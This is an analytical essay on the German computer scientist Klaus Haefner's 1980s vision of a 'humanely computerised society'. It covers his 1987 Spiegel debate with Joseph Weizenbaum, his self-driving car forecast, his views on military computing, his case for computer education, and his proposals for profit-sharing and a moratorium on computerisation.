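Haefner replied that he was no prophet. He did not know exactly where evolution would go, only roughly where it stood and which laws had mattered so far. He added that humans were still superior. When the interviewers had asked earlier whether computers would eventually become better than people, he had said he would not go that far, because a small part of human inner life remains unknown and so nobody can build "computer humans".

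This does not answer the charge, because "until now" leaves the future open and a machine can displace people without copying them, just as tractors replaced farm horses without resembling them. He could have drawn a better reply from his theory. Genes did not disappear when brains evolved, and human cells still depend on them, so a new kind of information processing can build on an older one without ending it. But this is only limited comfort, because most of the species that carried genes have died out even though genes survived.

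Weizenbaum's complaint that Haefner's idea of evolution was too hierarchical is weaker. He said that a lion remains a lion and a human a human, and that not everything has to develop from older forms. Haefner asked about chimpanzees, and he was right about the biology, because lions, chimpanzees and humans share ancestors. He then accepted that species had developed in parallel, but argued that technical evolution works differently, by bringing human knowledge together in an external store. On that account, computers depend on people for what they contain, though it doesn't follow that they always will.

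Weizenbaum continued to think about the idea. In February 1990 he gave a lecture in Klagenfurt, Austria, titled *Künstliche Intelligenz als Endlösung der Menschenfrage* ("Artificial Intelligence as the Final Solution of the Human Question") (Weizenbaum, 1990). He deliberately used the Nazis' term for the murder of the Jews.

The dispute with Haefner became a book in the same year. Michael Haller, the journalist credited with the *Spiegel* conversation, edited it for the Zurich publisher Pendo as *Weizenbaum contra Haefner*, adding the question whether computers are the better humans. Vienna's Kreisky Forum (2019) also lists a Piper edition among Weizenbaum's publications. The title changed the terms of the argument, which in 1987 had mainly been about what people can hand over to machines. A computer could take over a great many tasks without being a better human, and Haefner had never said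 it would be one. The two also agreed on more than "contra" suggests. Haefner had told Weizenbaum that he shared his view of military computing, and had described SDI, President Reagan's plan for a defence against nuclear missiles, as madness.

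## Haefner's plan for a humane computerised society

Haefner could not determine from his theory of evolution which uses of computers were good for people, so he needed a separate account of the society he wanted. He devoted 402 pages to that society's economics and politics in *Mensch und Computer im Jahre 2000* (Haefner, 1984). The third edition appeared two years later (Haefner, 1986).

The subtitle names the goal as *eine human computerisierte Gesellschaft*. *Human* is an adverb here, so "a humanely computerised society" is a closer translation than "humane computerised society". The German describes how a society adopts computers, whereas the English could also mean a humane society that has computers.

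In *Der Spiegel*'s 1987 interview with Joseph Weizenbaum, Haefner said the competent and critical use he hoped for would be possible only if people found a counterweight to the world of consumption.

Haefner rejected two alternatives. One was going back, which he called an illusion after Weizenbaum suggested that parents turn off the screens and read a story aloud every evening. But Weizenbaum's suggestion did not require a return to the past, since a family can read aloud and use a computer on the same evening. It was a small example of the counterweight that Haefner himself was looking for.

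The other was to leave development to the market. In a letter to FIfF-Kommunikation (1988), the newsletter of a West German association of computer scientists for peace and social responsibility, he warned against giving up critical discussion of computers in education, because the industry alone would then decide how information technology entered society. He asked whether his colleagues wanted that.

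### Why he expected computerisation to continue

Weizenbaum asked in 1987 who really wanted computers to turn science, work and perhaps family life upside down. Haefner answered that one must first ask what has always driven people, and he named three motives:

- **Saving effort.** His books had called this laziness. People want to work efficiently so that they have more free time.
- **Curiosity.** People have always wanted to know everything, and computers bring them much closer to that.
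- **Power.** Many people constantly try to extend their influence, and computers are an effective instrument for this too.

Since computers serve all three motives, people will keep using them for more and more purposes. On this view, the open question is how to live with computers.

Weizenbaum himself supplied some evidence for the first motive. His own computer was in the workshop for a week to get a 20-megabyte hard disk, and he admitted he really missed it. He usually prepared his students' exercises at home, but that week he had to go to the university and use a terminal there, which he found laborious.

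The motives Haefner finds in human nature explain why people want computers, but not which systems they will get. A clerk may want a word processor so she doesn't have to retype letters, while her employer wants to use it to count her keystrokes. Haefner's list covers both wishes, but the outcome depends on who has more say in the office.

Weizenbaum objected that sellers manipulate people's needs. Haefner said this was nothing new, and Weizenbaum replied that its extent was new. He gave the example of the television remote control. He said that every set would soon have one, that the head of his laboratory expected voice control within a few years, and that viewers might one day only have to think of a programme. Haefner answered that behaviour had always changed in this way, as when simple telephone calls largely replaced the more complicated process of sending post.

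This reply misses part of the objection. The telephone shows that new technology changes habits, but Weizenbaum was asking whether people would have wanted the product if nobody had needed to sell it. Haefner could have said that advertisers don't create the wish to save effort but only direct it towards a product. That would preserve his list of motives, but it would also make strong sales poor evidence that a product improves anyone's life. Later in the conversation he said that he too was worried about growing commercial pressure, which brought him closer to Weizenbaum's view.

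### The automatic camera and the loss of meaning

The interviewers doubted that freedom from routine work would make people more creative, because leisure had become more passive as working hours fell. Haefner agreed that this was a problem for most people, and he had noticed it in photography. A photographer with a good manual camera has to deal with light and depth of focus, but the cameras then selling in huge numbers required only the press of a button.

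Weizenbaum remembered Kodak signs at viewpoints in California's national parks that told visitors to set the aperture to f/11 and the exposure time to 1/250 of a second. A picture taken at f/8 and 1/500 of a second would be equally bright, because the wider aperture admits twice as much light, but less of the scene would be sharp. A photographer might want that to separate a face from the mountains behind it. An automatic camera makes this choice for its owner. The signs had already made it for people with manual cameras, which suggests that automation was not the only cause of the passivity Haefner disliked.

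The example shows a difficulty in his plan. The humane society needs competent, critical people, but the wish to save effort, which makes computerisation hard to stop, also leads people to buy machines that require no skill. Haefner attributed part of the problem to software design. He said that most programs still did not allow free, creative work, and he called the interface between human and machine the central problem of computerising everyday life. A better interface can let photographers choose the aperture again, but it can't give them the desire to do so.

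Haefner thought people needed a sense of purpose for that. In his view, religion and education had once given people a system of meaning to guide them, which balanced the pressure to consume. That system had left a gap, and new technology was quickly filling it. Many young people were greedy for computers because they saw a false meaning in them. He also thought that many of them could not converse properly and found a screen more pleasant because they could play with it at any time.

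Haefner offered no evidence for this diagnosis, and his own list of motives suggests a simpler one, that a teenager who spends the night writing a program may be curious. Churches and schools had taught obedience along with meaning, so their decline was not purely a loss. Haefner seems to have recognised this, since he hoped for new and humane systems of meaning rather than a return to the old ones.

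### The car that drives itself

Haefner was much more enthusiastic about automation on the road. Zwischengas' *The car is stupid* (2016) reproduces a forecast he gave in 1986 to *ADAC Motorwelt*, the magazine of West Germany's motoring club. He thought mobility did not justify the number of deaths and injuries. He said that cars were stupid and human drivers unreliable, so a computer should take over. Aircraft, he argued, already took off and landed automatically, ships crossed long distances on autopilot, and missiles steered themselves to their targets.

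A journey would work as follows:

1. The driver inserts an electronic card as a key, and the car asks on a screen or aloud whether the driver or the autopilot will drive.
2. If the driver chooses the autopilot, he gives the town, street and house number, and can then relax in a swivel chair.
3. The computer finds a route on a digital road map. It works out the car's position from satellites and from the car's movements on the map.
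4. Three television cameras watch the traffic and read the signs, and ultrasonic sensors cover the area close to the car.

The third step combines two methods because each corrects the other. A satellite position that is 50 metres out may not show which of two parallel streets the car is on. If the car turns left after 200 metres and only one of the streets has a left turn there, the computer can rule out the other.

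Haefner said that such a car would obey the traffic rules, would not drink and would lose no time to shock. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres in a second, so a driver who takes a second to react may hit a child whom a faster system would have avoided. This assumes that the system recognises the child. Haefner's comparisons with aircraft, ships and missiles were misleading on this point, because aircraft and ships mostly move through empty space and missiles do not have to give way to other traffic. Interpreting the camera images was the hard part, and Haefner gave it only half a sentence in his forecast.

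The equipment would have added about 12,500 marks to the price of a car in 1986, and Haefner expected this to fall to between 3,000 and 5,000 marks. Zwischengas found the description astonishingly close to the self-driving cars of 2016 but the timing far too optimistic, since the magazine had been discussing the car of the year 2000. By 2025, Waymo, a sister company of Google, was carrying paying passengers without a driver in several American cities, but most private cars still needed a person ready to drive.

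Haefner regretted that automatic cameras made their owners passive, yet he recommended self-driving cars, whose passengers would sit just as passively in swivel chairs. The difference is defensible, because making the picture is much of the point of photography as a hobby, while most people drive to get somewhere, and bad drivers kill other people. But he never stated a rule for deciding which skills people should keep, and a humane computerised society would need one.

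### Military computers

Haefner drew the line most clearly at war. He spoke of a "three-minute cycle" in his warning about a nuclear inferno, which Seitz and Treml quote from a 1984 volume published by the Protestant academy in Loccum. Three minutes is hardly enough time to find out whether an alarm is false. In November 1979, American warning centres had displayed a massive Soviet attack because data from an exercise had entered the live system.

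In 1987 Haefner and Weizenbaum discussed whether military demand drove the whole technology. Weizenbaum had joked that the computer was a solution in search of a problem, since advertisers recommended home computers for storing recipes. Haefner disagreed, saying it began as the solution to a military problem, calculating ballistic trajectories quickly. Weizenbaum accepted this and argued that civilian products were largely by-products of military technology. More than 25 years earlier, a colleague at the arms manufacturer Lockheed had shown him a tiny cassette for steering missiles, and such cassettes had taken almost twenty years to reach office dictation machines.

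The interviewers asked whether people would one day be consuming the waste products of SDI, the missile defence programme, and Haefner saw that danger. Weizenbaum suspected that the computer industry had first offered the government enormous computing power and then looked for a problem to use it on. Haefner called this a chicken-and-egg question. He agreed with Weizenbaum about the military but objected to the generalisation. He said factory owners had their own reasons for using robots, which made possible "the dream of capitalism", production around the clock in three shifts.

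SDI counts against Haefner's argument from human motives, because it served the desire for power as well as any computer system could. If that motive made computerisation unstoppable, it should have made SDI unstoppable too. But the American government ended the programme in 1993 without building the shield, even though computers had become much faster. People can therefore refuse a particular system even if they can't halt the technology as a whole.

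### Critical competence

In a 1988 letter, Haefner replied to Hans-Jörg Kreowski, a colleague at Bremen who had called basic information technology education for everyone nonsense. Haefner wrote that he meant a cultural technique like reading and writing, which changes how people organise their thinking, rather than learning to operate a machine. He argued that democracy depends considerably on citizens' ability to deal with written texts, and compared Kreowski to the medieval monks who had written against using books in teaching.

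The comparison with reading is a good one, but it also shows that the plan lacks a link between understanding technology and having a say in its use. A citizen who can read a bill can object to it, but her objection counts only if she has a vote. Joachim Hertzberg, an artificial intelligence researcher, made this link in a letter in the same issue of FIfF-Kommunikation. West German employees had a legal right to a say in some of their firms' decisions, but Hertzberg thought this right meant little if they did not understand the technology in question. Employees who did understand it could argue for systems that improved their work instead of systems that mainly replaced them.

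Michael Lange, who worked on school curricula in Hesse, distinguished between operating a machine and judging it. He wrote that driving licences at school would be rubbish, but that he would welcome lessons on what car traffic does to the environment and the economy. Haefner had asked for a "computer driving licence". The name was a poor fit for the critical ability he was defending by 1988.

### Sharing the profits of automation

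In *Die neue Bildungskrise* (p. 269), Haefner called for ways to distribute the profits of automatic production "appropriately". If a factory pays 100 workers 40,000 marks a year each, and robots then allow it to make the same goods with 20, the wage bill falls from 4 million marks to 800,000. If the robots cost a million a year, 2.2 million is left over. Without some rule for sharing it, that money goes to the owners or, where competition is strong, to customers through lower prices, and the 80 former workers get little of it.

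Seitz and Treml mocked the proposal, yet their own analysis gives a reason for it. They expected fewer and fewer people to earn enough to take part in the new technology, and thought the loss of purchasing power would eventually limit industrial growth. Manufacturers would then have an interest in sharing with workers, though each would prefer its competitors to pay. A tax could solve that problem, and so could an industry-wide agreement on shorter hours at full pay. The word "appropriately" leaves open which of these to choose and how large the workers' share should be.

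### An agreement to slow computerisation

When the interviewers asked where people could find a counterweight to consumption, Haefner said the simplest means would be an agreement like the SALT arms control agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. It would slow computerisation until people had found new, humane systems of meaning. The English translation calls this a "memorandum", but he probably said *Moratorium*, an agreed pause, because he was describing a way to slow computerisation.

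SALT would be a difficult model for a treaty on computers to follow. The 1972 agreement froze the number of missile launchers, which each side could count by satellite, but it did not limit the warheads on each missile, so both sides fitted several. Similarly, if a treaty limited the number of computers, manufacturers would build faster ones, and inspectors could not count programs by satellite. It is also unclear who would decide that people had found enough meaning for the pause to end.

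Haefner gave up the idea for a different reason, saying that a democracy based on competition could not enforce such an agreement and that no majority would support it. Competition is a good reason for one country not to slow down alone. Haefner had made this argument in 1986, when he warned that the Japanese and Americans would overtake German carmakers who thought only of the fun of driving. But a treaty that bound every country would remove much of the disadvantage of slowing down, which is the purpose of modelling it on arms control.

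Haefner's prediction about the majority was less certain than he made it sound. Seitz and Treml report that Baden-Württemberg's education ministry wanted a new school subject, nature and technology, to counter young people's growing scepticism about technology, which suggests that officials did not think the public was eager for computers. Sceptics would not necessarily have supported a treaty, but Haefner dismissed the treaty without any sign that he had tested public opinion. In 1982 he had written that people lacked the strength to slow the development. By 1987 he wanted them to slow it but still thought they would not, so he could only hope that they would keep further computerisation on course.
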